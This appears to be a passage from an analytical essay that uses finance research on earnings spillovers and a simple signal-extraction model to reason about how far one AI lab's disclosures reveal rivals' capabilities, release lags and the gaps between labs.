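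The draft then tested a trading strategy much like the one in Thomas and Zhang's study. Among companies that reported twice a year, it bought the 20% whose shares had done worst on American news in a quarter when they did not report, and bet against the 20% whose shares had done best. This earned 0.84% over the three days around the companies' next reports. There was no significant reversal after quarters in which the same companies had reported, or among companies that reported every quarter. The difference in sensitivity was threefold in the draft and almost twofold in the published version, so its size seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

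Companies that report rarely may be unusual in other ways, but the main comparison is between different quarters for the same companies, which removes most of this problem. The draft also covers some European companies that switched to quarterly reporting around 2007. Their shares became less sensitive to American news in the quarters when they had not previously reported, with no change in the others. This is good evidence that the missing reports had caused the extra sensitivity.

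Shares around the world were about twice as sensitive to bad American earnings news as to good, and the difference was especially large for companies in a silent quarter.

Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in China. When a smaller company had published its own earnings in the month before an industry leader reported, its share price still moved on the leader's news, but investors did not overreact. The American Accounting Association's *Does More Frequent Financial Reporting Bring the Future Forward?* summarises a study of US companies between 1954 and 1972, when regulators were requiring more frequent reports. As companies reported more often, their share prices became better predictors of future earnings.

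So although a rival's news should count for more when a lab has disclosed little, outsiders will probably give it too much weight.

### Mistaking a shared cause for an effect

Peers' shares may move because of something other than the report, as in the example of airlines and fuel prices. *Intra-industry information releases* tested for such a factor by modelling how companies' shares tend to move together for reasons other than the market as a whole. Some of the results changed with the method, but the study still concluded, like Foster, that one company's earnings contained news about others in its industry.

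An overlooked factor matters a great deal when asking what effect one airline's earnings report had on another airline's share price. If cheap fuel lifted both airlines' shares, the second airline's shares would have risen even if the first had reported nothing. The overlooked factor matters less when only predicting the second airline's earnings. Cheap fuel helps both companies, so high earnings at one are a sign of high earnings at the other, whether or not the report influenced anyone.

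Most people judging an AI lab only need a prediction. If two labs both improve because faster chips have arrived, a result from one is useful evidence about the other, even if neither learned from its rival. But a regulator considering restricting what labs publish needs to know whether lab B would have progressed more slowly if lab A had kept its result secret, which can't be determined from a correlation between the two labs' results.

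The common factor can still cause prediction errors. Suppose an investor raises her forecast for the second airline when fuel gets cheaper, and raises it again when the first airline reports high earnings. If cheap fuel explains those earnings, she has counted it twice. The past relationship between the airlines' earnings can also change. If the second airline has already agreed a fixed price for next year's fuel, a fall in the market price will help the first airline but not the second.

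### Counting one event many times

If 20 companies' shares rise when a competitor reports good earnings, an analyst may be tempted to treat this as 20 separate pieces of evidence. But they all rose on the same day, and some other news about the industry could have lifted them all. When every pair of companies has the same correlation $\rho$ between their abnormal returns, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about the average is:

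$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 20 companies provide about as much information as seven independent observations, and 100 companies provide about as much as nine. Adding more companies never brings the total to ten, so to learn more, the analyst needs more announcements on different days.

In the study by Kim, Lacina and Park, each manager's forecast supplied about 20 of the 5,041 observations. If observations from the same forecast had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would be equivalent to about 1,750 independent observations, and the margin of error on an average would be about 1.7 times the margin calculated by ignoring the correlation.

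Researchers usually deal with this by "clustering", which means calculating the margin of error so that it allows for links between observations in the same group. Arif and De George clustered by country and quarter in their draft because they had matched many companies to each American announcement. Duan and colleagues clustered only by company, which allows for similarities between one company's results at different times but not for many companies reacting to the same news. Their margins of error may therefore be too narrow.

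Investors seem to make a similar mistake. According to *Private Information Production*, Thomas and Zhang found that overreaction was weaker when the first company in an industry reported and grew stronger as others followed. LeCompte notes that overreaction may be greater when several early reports seem to confirm a trend. If four shops report good sales because consumers everywhere are spending more, the fourth report adds much less information than the first, yet investors appear to become more confident with each one.

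### Believing a false report

Sometimes the peer's news is untrue. WorldCom, a large American telecommunications company, admitted that it had overstated its earnings by about \$9 billion between 1999 and early 2002. It also falsified reports of the volume of internet traffic. Competitors believed that demand was growing quickly and that WorldCom was making large profits from it, so they spent heavily on their own networks.

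*The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms' Investments* (Beatty, Liao and Yu, 2011) quotes Charles Noski, a former vice chairman of AT&T, who recalled that AT&T constantly studied WorldCom's public information and would "try to figure out how they were doing it all". AT&T was still puzzled, despite having experts, its own traffic data and a strong reason to get the answer right. The Eastern Management Group argued that WorldCom's projections had led other carriers to misallocate a substantial part of the \$90 billion they invested. The industry ended up using only 2.5% to 3% of its fibre-optic capacity.

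The false accounts cannot explain the whole boom. Annual investment in telecommunications infrastructure more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, and the overstatement of earnings that WorldCom admitted to began only in 1999.

Beatty and colleagues collected 35 accounting frauds at Fortune 500 companies, each in a different industry, to see whether WorldCom was typical. They compared 2,305 peers in the same narrow industries with companies in neighbouring ones, before and during each fraud. In the first and second years after a fraud began, the peers' capital investment was about 20% higher than before, relative to the comparison group. The increase was larger when the fraudulent company had overstated its earnings by more.

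A boom that encouraged both the fraud and the investment is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Peers' investment did not rise significantly in the year before the fraud or in the year it began, and it returned to its earlier level afterwards. The effect was also no stronger in fast-growing or highly competitive industries, where booms would be most likely to encourage fraud. However, this evidence comes from only 35 frauds.

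Peers seem to have believed the false figures. They responded to overstated earnings about as much as to the earnings that the companies later restated, and their executives bought more of their own companies' shares during the frauds. The extra investment was concentrated in industries where the same stock analysts covered both the fraudulent company and its peers. Analysts also gave the peers better recommendations in these years, so they probably helped spread the mistake. For at least three years, investment made during a fraud was less closely linked to later cash flows than earlier investment was.

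The effect appeared only when the fraud involved revenue, which competitors would read as a sign of demand. A false claim is most damaging when it seems to be evidence of opportunities open to every firm. Similarly, if an AI lab exaggerated what a new training method could do, outsiders might overestimate every lab that could copy it.

The published version, *The spillover effect of fraudulent financial reporting on peer firms' investments* (Beatty, Liao and Yu, 2013), adds that frauds especially likely to be discovered do not explain the result. *Do False Financial Statements Distort Peer Firms' Decisions?* (Li, 2016) found similar distortions among peers of a larger group of companies that had faced enforcement action, including in the peers' research and advertising decisions. Neither study can include undiscovered frauds.

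Each of these errors suggests a question to ask before using news about lab A to judge lab B:

| Error | Question about the AI lab |
|---|---|
| Overreaction | Is there evidence that B resembles A in this field, beyond people mentioning them together? |
| Misjudged precision | How often has B matched this kind of result before, and how quickly? |
| Scarce reporting | What did B last disclose about its own models, and how long ago? |
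| Omitted common factor | Does the estimate for B already include the chips or methods that explain A's result? |
| Correlated observations | How many independent causes are there behind the announcements that seem to agree? |
| False peer reports | Has anyone outside A checked its claim? |

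## How far unreleased models lead, and how closely rivals follow

An outsider who wants to judge lab B from lab A's news needs to know roughly how long labs hold models before releasing them and how long rivals take to catch up. A few dated cases give some idea of the delay before release. Benchmark scores can be used to estimate how far rivals trail, but they cover only released models.

### How long labs have held models back

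*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives two examples of long lags. One is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pre-training about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI spent much of that time on further work, and Field and colleagues cite its statement that safety research, risk assessment and refinement took six months.

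The other example is o1, OpenAI's first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024, but the method behind it, known as Q*, had existed since at least November 2023. The method was therefore at least ten months old by the release, though an early version was presumably weaker than o1. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about the technique while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew it.

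Claude Mythos Preview became public knowledge much faster. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, according to hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's documentation. On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic could compare it only with models it knew about, which would not have included any its rivals were keeping secret. Anthropic published its test results in its *System Card* (2026) on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, a gap Shlegeris rounds to a month.

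The public could read about Mythos, but Anthropic gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone on April 16, it conceded that the new model was weaker than Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) released a successor in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

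| Model | Start of the lag | End of the lag | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Method exists by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Test results, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Release of a successor, June 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
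| Model 2 | Internal use by July 15, 2026 | Disclosure, August 14, 2026 | At least 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | Under test by August 14, 2026 | Release, September 3, 2026 | At least 3 weeks |

A good part of the drop in the table from ten months to a few weeks comes from counting the lags from different points. The lag for GPT-4 starts before post-training, while the lag for Mythos starts once staff were already using the model, so the table doesn't establish a steady fall. Shlegeris also picked GPT-4 and o1 because they were big surprises, which may favor long lags. However, the table can't include models that no lab has ever disclosed, and those may have the longest lags.

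### Model 2 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, which covers its systems as of July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as describing a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell.

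Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depended on the measure. On Anthropic's own capabilities index it scored 1.5 points higher, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, converts to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so this test does not simply track general ability, and a difference of a few points may mean little. Still, Model 2 beat both earlier models by a clear margin at the kind of work Anthropic wanted it for, which an outsider who knew only the index would have missed.

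thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic had no reason to give an internal tool the full range of general skills, and presumes that for internal purposes the model was several releases ahead. The second step goes further than the evidence. Anthropic said that the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was unusually large. That sets an upper limit on the lead but doesn't show that it came anywhere near the limit.

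The lead over publicly available models may also have been brief. Within weeks of the disclosure, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It is unclear whether they matched Model 2 at research.

Even a short delay before release can give a lab time for more safety tests. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add such tests after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It announced Astra on September 3 but limited the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

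Two days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes his explanation that productivity had risen so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux had reason to praise the model, and his account covers only some of one team's product plans, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models were six months ahead.

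OpenAI's own figures, which Liberty also reports, measure the amount of work rather than its results. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than \$600 of computing a day at customer prices. Much of that work may have been checking, repetition or dead ends.

Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a more capable model that it still had not released.

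### Two and a half months, or "far more powerful"

Shlegeris estimated how many months of foresight insider knowledge is worth. He compared working at a leading AI company, with access to everything an employee would normally learn, to owning a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know as an outsider some months later. He would be indifferent between the two if the crystal ball saw about 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar. He wrote this in April or early May 2026, after the Mythos test results, and said he was not very sure of it.

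The 2.5-month figure measures information that would help make AI go well, and Shlegeris considers knowledge of how companies train models to behave safely more important for that than knowledge of what unreleased models can do. He is also an outsider who hears industry gossip and talks to lab researchers, so someone who reads only the news would learn more from a job at a lab than he would. And an employee sees mostly one company's secrets. The best unreleased model's lead over the best public one could therefore be longer or shorter than 2.5 months.

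Six months later, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

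Mills's sources were closer to the models than Shlegeris was, but they gave no scores and no estimate in months. The two dozen people, from two companies, may all have had the same few models in mind, so their accounts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Some public work does support them, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the replies she quotes, neither company denied the gap. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company.

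The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because even a short lag can mean a large difference in capability when a new model is a big improvement on the last one. In March 2026, an Anthropic employee could truthfully have called Mythos far more powerful than anything the public had, although outsiders were only weeks from reading its test results. Shlegeris himself similarly noted that two months of inside information would be worth much more if progress sped up.

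Shlegeris and Mills disagree about where the insiders' advantage was heading. Shlegeris expected it to shrink in the near term, because competition was forcing companies to release models soon after finishing them. He thought this might reverse if one company pulled so far ahead that it no longer faced that pressure. Mills describes two companies that were still competing hard but hesitated to release their models because they could not make them safe enough. If her sources are right, the release lag had started to grow for a reason that his estimate did not allow for, and 2.5 months is probably too low for late 2026.

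### How far apart the public models are

Outsiders usually measure the rival lag by choosing a level of performance and noting when each lab first released a model that reached it. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Its data up to December 2025 give these dates for two levels, with the delay behind OpenAI in brackets:

| Lab | First public model scoring 140 or more | First public model scoring 146 or more |
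|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, December 17, 2024 | o3, April 16, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 (2.3 months) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 (5.5 months) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 9, 2025 (3.7 months) | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, June 17, 2025 (2.0 months) |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini, April 9, 2025 (3.7 months) | Grok 4, July 9, 2025 (2.8 months) |
| DeepSeek | R1 update, May 28, 2025 (5.3 months) | None by December 2025 |

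The leading American labs followed one another within two to six months, and both the leader and the order of the followers changed. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had the highest score at 154.0, ahead of OpenAI at 152.0 and Anthropic at 149.9, though the margins of error overlapped.

These delays are sensitive to the level chosen. DeepSeek's original R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, so lowering the level from 140 to 139 cuts DeepSeek's delay from over five months to about one month and moves it ahead of Anthropic.

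Most published estimates compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three.

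The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until a better one does. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 when it came out on July 25, 2025. OpenAI's o3 had been the first closed model to beat that score, on April 16, so the lag was a little over three months. By mid-December, no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to eight months. Given the margin of error, Qwen's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 142.0 to 147.8, which would put its lag at release anywhere from about seven months to six weeks.

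The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that open-weight models caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after its release. Nathan Lambert puts the historical range at 6 to 18 months in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects.

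The gap also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found open-weight models further behind in cybersecurity than Raschka found them overall. Even with that lag, the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to a report from the same month listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

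### What the public gap leaves out

All of these figures compare released models. Suppose lab A reaches a capability at time $t_A$ and releases it after a lag of $r_A$, and lab B does so at $t_B$ with a lag of $r_B$. The gap that the public sees is:

$$G = (t_B + r_B) - (t_A + r_A) = (t_B - t_A) + (r_B - r_A)$$

An outsider wants to know the rival lag, $t_B - t_A$. The public gap equals this lag only if both labs hold their models back for the same length of time.

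Release dates can understate a lab's lead by months, as they did with reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, but OpenAI had had the method for at least ten months before the preview. If DeepSeek held R1 back for one month, which is a guess, it reached the method about 4 + 10 − 1 = 13 months after OpenAI. The gap in capability was longer than four months but shorter than thirteen, since OpenAI's early version was not yet o1.

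The same correction applies to Raschka's estimate. If the leading closed labs hold their models for two months longer before release than Kimi's developer does, the three-month gap between public releases means that Kimi's developer is five months behind.

An unreleased model isn't necessarily ahead of every public one. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of guesses about the industry at the start of April 2026, raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models were more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones.

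### Why labs stay close

Labs copy one another's ideas, and often they need only know that something works to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had shown it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some trained with several times less computing power.

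Some ideas occur to more than one lab. According to Shlegeris, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Other ideas spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. The labs also buy many of their chips from the same suppliers, and they buy access to each other's models. Liberty cites reports that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, so Meta's engineers get Anthropic's public models as soon as everyone else does.

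A lab can also distil a rival's models, training on their answers to copy abilities without knowing how the rival produced them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens, which is not an enormous amount, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation works better when the model learning from the answers is larger. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power needed to get close to the leaders severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. A lab also still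 needs its own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

A lab that relies on distillation will score close to its rival without having the rival's methods, so the gap in scores understates the gap in know-how, as Shlegeris points out. Such a lab can also copy only what it can query. In Epoch's example, even a lab with a perfect recipe would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

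### What could pull them apart

Computing power is the most obvious possible advantage for closed labs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold difference. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could also gain an advantage by continuously training their models on user feedback, most of which developers of downloadable models never see.

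Labs could also stop releasing their best models, so that rivals couldn't distil them. In six of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers expected companies to hold models back partly to keep their capabilities from spreading. Others doubted that secrecy would last, because insiders leak and companies like to boast.

A lab's unreleased model matters most if it speeds up work on the next one. In April 2026 this effect seemed modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, but made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better methods, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from bigger training runs and more data. The same estimates put Anthropic's speed-up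 above OpenAI's and well above Google DeepMind's.

Whether such differences add up depends, as Liberty puts it, on whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to competitors. Let $L$ be the leader's advantage in months. Suppose each month of advantage lets the leader gain a further $k$ months every month, while rivals close a fraction $d$ of the gap by copying:

$$L_{t+1} = (1 + k - d)\,L_t$$

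Suppose a lab has a three-month lead. Each month, rivals close a fraction $d$ of the lead, and the lab's own research adds a fraction $k$. With $d$ at 0.15, the lead shrinks to less than a month within a year if $k$ is 0.05, but grows to more than five months if $k$ is 0.20. These numbers are invented, and real progress comes in jumps, but the lead grows whenever $k$ is larger than $d$. Withholding models lowers $d$ because rivals have less to copy, and raises $k$ because the lab has more computing power left for research.

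Nobody outside the labs can measure $k$, and the labs themselves are struggling to do so. In its August report, Anthropic set a warning level at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up, and judged that it had not reached this level. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models.

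## A model for reasoning from one lab to another

A lab's good news should raise our estimate of its rivals' capabilities only to the extent that it reflects progress shared by all the leading labs, and outsiders have to guess how much of it does. *Earnings Announcements and Systematic Risk* (Savor and Wilson, 2011) describes a similar "signal extraction problem" for investors, who see a company's total earnings but not how much came from conditions that also affect other companies.

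A small model shows how much of a surprise at lab A to carry over to lab B. Its numbers are assumptions, and different numbers give quite different answers.

### The equations

The model measures capability in months of progress. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, or 8 points on its index, so one month equaled about two points.

Let $m$ be the level that an outsider expects the leading labs' best unreleased models to have reached by now. Lab $i$'s true level is:

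$$\theta_i = m + F + u_i$$

The shared component $F$ is how far the leading labs as a group are ahead of that expectation, or behind it if $F$ is negative. The private component $u_i$ is how far lab $i$ differs from the group. Both average zero, and neither helps to predict the other. The private components are also unrelated across labs and equally variable.

A's disclosure reveals its level with an error $e$, perhaps because A chose a flattering test or because the outsider misjudged how many months a score is worth. The surprise is the disclosed level minus $m$:

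$$S_A = F + u_A + e$$

The outsider wants to predict how far B is from $m$, which is $F + u_B$, by multiplying A's surprise by some weight, now called $k$. The prediction misses by $F + u_B - kS_A$, and the average squared miss is:

$$(1-k)^2\,\mathrm{var}(F) + \mathrm{var}(u) + k^2\,[\mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(e)]$$

A larger $k$ captures more of the shared progress, which shrinks the first term. It also attributes more of A's private strengths and of the disclosure's error to B, which increases the last term. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best compromise:

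$$k = \frac{\mathrm{var}(F)}{\mathrm{var}(F) + \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

Putting this $k$ back into the squared miss gives the variance that remains in the estimate of B:

$$\mathrm{var}(u) + (1-k)\,\mathrm{var}(F)$$

Since $k$ is always below 1, the estimate for B should move by less than A's surprise. $k$ is the slope an outsider would get by regressing B's surprises on A's over many announcements, much as Ramnath did with the first and later companies to report in an industry.

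$\mathrm{var}(F)$ measures how unsure the outsider is about the group's level, not how similar the labs are. An outsider who has already worked out that level from chip purchases, leaks and earlier announcements has a small $\mathrm{var}(F)$, and should hardly change their view of B when A announces something, however much the two labs have in common. Stock prices behave in roughly this way. Patton and Verardo (2012), in *Does beta move with news?*, found that a company's shares move more closely with the market on the day it reports earnings, and that the effect is larger when the report resolves more uncertainty.

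### A six-month surprise

Suppose the standard deviations are 4 months for $F$, 2 for $u$ and 1 for $e$. The variances are their squares, so $k$ = 16 / (16 + 4 + 1) = 0.76. If A's disclosure is six months better than expected, the estimate for B rises by 0.76 × 6 = 4.6 months. The estimate for A rises by 5.7 months, slightly less than six because the disclosure may be wrong.

The news reduces the standard deviation of the outsider's estimate for B from √(16 + 4) = 4.5 months to √(4 + 0.24 × 16) = 2.8 months.

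If the components follow normal distributions, these figures also give probabilities. A regulator might want to know the chance that B is at least five months above $m$ if some dangerous ability is likely at that level. That level is 1.12 standard deviations above the old estimate, so the chance was 13%. It is only 0.15 standard deviations above the new one, so the chance is now 44%.

Doubling the standard deviation of the private component to 4 months changes the answers a good deal:

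| | $u$ of 2 months | $u$ of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weight $k$ | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Rise in the estimate for B | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Uncertainty about B before the news | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Uncertainty about B after the news | 2.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Chance B is 5 or more months above $m$, before | 13% | 19% |
| Chance B is 5 or more months above $m$, after | 44% | 34% |

Greater differences between labs make it more likely that B is far ahead when no lab has announced anything, but less likely once A has announced good news. An outsider who treats the labs as interchangeable would raise the estimate for B by the full six months however much the labs differ. This mistake is similar to the overreaction that researchers have found in stock markets.

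### How large the private component is

The choice between 2 and 4 months matters. By Epoch AI's dates for two levels of its index, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI trailed OpenAI by an average of 3.3 months. Rivals would trail the leader by about that much on average if the private components of four labs had a standard deviation of 2.4 months, which is closer to 2 than to 4, at least for models released in 2024 and 2025. Unreleased models could differ more, because labs hold them back for different lengths of time.

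Public models have also been getting closer to one another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%. One developer can hold several of the top ten places, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

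Developers tended to improve most where they were weakest. In a category where a developer was 10 points further behind its best rival, its next release gained 4.8 points more. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, although Raman and colleagues concluded that noise in the ratings could not explain all of it. A lead measured a year ago is therefore weak evidence of a lead today.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers a rough real-world counterpart to the split between $F$ and $u$. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributes 32% of the differences in their scores on a broad knowledge test to the computing power used in training, 7% to progress shared by all developers, 14% to the developer's own know-how, and 47% to whatever was peculiar to the model. Progress that lifts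 all the models of a period can't explain why those models differ from one another, so the 7% doesn't show that $F$ is small.

The peculiarities make it hard to pin down $u_B$ from B's past. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile turned computing power into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. GPT-4.5 had the highest score in the last period studied but was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

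However, most of the 809 models were far from the frontier. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to computing power, which suggests that leading labs with similar amounts of it will have similar models. Their data exclude reasoning models, and a third party estimated the computing power behind several closed models. Growth in computing power belongs in $F$ when all the labs buy more chips, but one lab's unusually large purchase belongs in its $u$.

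### Why more rivals help less and less

If $n$ rivals each disclose their level, their private components and errors tend to cancel out when the outsider averages them. What is left is a better estimate of $F$. The variance that remains for B is:

$$\mathrm{var}(u) + \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{var}(F)} + \dfrac{n}{\mathrm{var}(u)+\mathrm{var}(e)}}$$

The fraction shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but $\mathrm{var}(u)$ does not change. Even if the outsider learned $F$ exactly, they would be just as uncertain about B's private component, because rivals' disclosures contain no information about it.

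Hart and Jorgensen show theoretically that as a portfolio includes more companies, its return comes to depend only on the information common to all of them. We can therefore learn a lot about an industry from a portfolio's return, but little about what sets one company apart.

The position is worse if the disclosures share an error $c$. All the labs might report scores on a benchmark whose questions have leaked into everyone's training data, or the outsider might have converted every score into months with the same wrong exchange rate. Averaging does nothing to remove such an error. With unlimited disclosures the outsider would learn $F + c$ exactly, but still couldn't tell how much of it was $F$, and the variance for B could fall no lower than:

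$$\mathrm{var}(u) + \frac{\mathrm{var}(F)\,\mathrm{var}(c)}{\mathrm{var}(F)+\mathrm{var}(c)}$$

With the original standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1 months, and a common error of 2 months in the last column, the uncertainty about B falls as follows:

| Rivals that disclose | Uncertainty about B, separate errors only | With a common error as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
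| 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The first rival's disclosure provides most of the information. When rivals' disclosures share a common error, going from one rival to ten improves the estimate by less than half a month.

The benefit of adding more companies levels off in the same way when their share returns are correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar ceilings for related sources more generally. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are related because they share information. Five commentators who have all read the same leaked memo are an example.

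Savor and Wilson found that companies due to report early in the quarter earned abnormal returns 0.24 percentage points higher than companies with ordinary dates, and those due to report late earned 0.45 points less. They argue that investors learn more about the economy from early reports, which makes early reporters' shares riskier, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. The pattern may reflect the special value of early news, but the evidence is indirect because early and late reporters may differ in other ways.

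To reduce the uncertainty about B below the floor, an outsider needs evidence about B itself.

### When the best lab is the one that announces

In the model so far, A is a lab picked at random. But a lab that has just pulled ahead has more to announce, so the lab making an announcement is often the leader.

Suppose four labs are equal as far as the outsider knows, and the best of them announces. *Order statistics for normal distributions* gives a general formula for the expected value of a ranked draw from a normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) implies that the largest of four draws will on average be this many standard deviations above the mean:

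$$4\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^3\,\phi(x)\,dx \approx 1.03$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a smaller draw. The four private components average zero, so the other three labs average 1.03 / 3 = 0.34 standard deviations below the mean. The leader is therefore 1.37 standard deviations ahead of a typical rival, or about 2.7 months when the standard deviation of $u$ is 2 months and 5.5 months when it is 4.

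An outsider who ignores this will overrate the rivals. In the example of the six-month surprise, with $u$ at 2 months, the best of four labs should beat $m$ by about 2.1 months even if the group is exactly where the outsider expected, so only 3.9 of the six months are unexpected. B also starts 0.7 months below $m$, because the outsider now knows that it isn't the leader. The weight on the unexpected 3.9 months rises slightly to 0.88, since the best of four labs varies less than a single lab does. The new estimate for B is 0.88 × 3.9 − 0.7, or about 2.8 months above $m$ instead of 4.6. The chance that B is at least five months above $m$ is about 15%, hardly more than before the announcement, instead of 44%.

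This large correction assumes that the leader always announces and nobody else does. If A announced because it had a conference that week, the original 4.6 months still holds. In most cases, the right figure is probably somewhere between the two.

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder tends to be someone who has overvalued the item, as *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates* explains in a model where the bidders' errors may be related. If labs decide whether to announce based on their own test results, the lab that announces tends to be both good and lucky in its tests. Its disclosure probably overstates its level, so outsiders should lower their estimates for both A and B.

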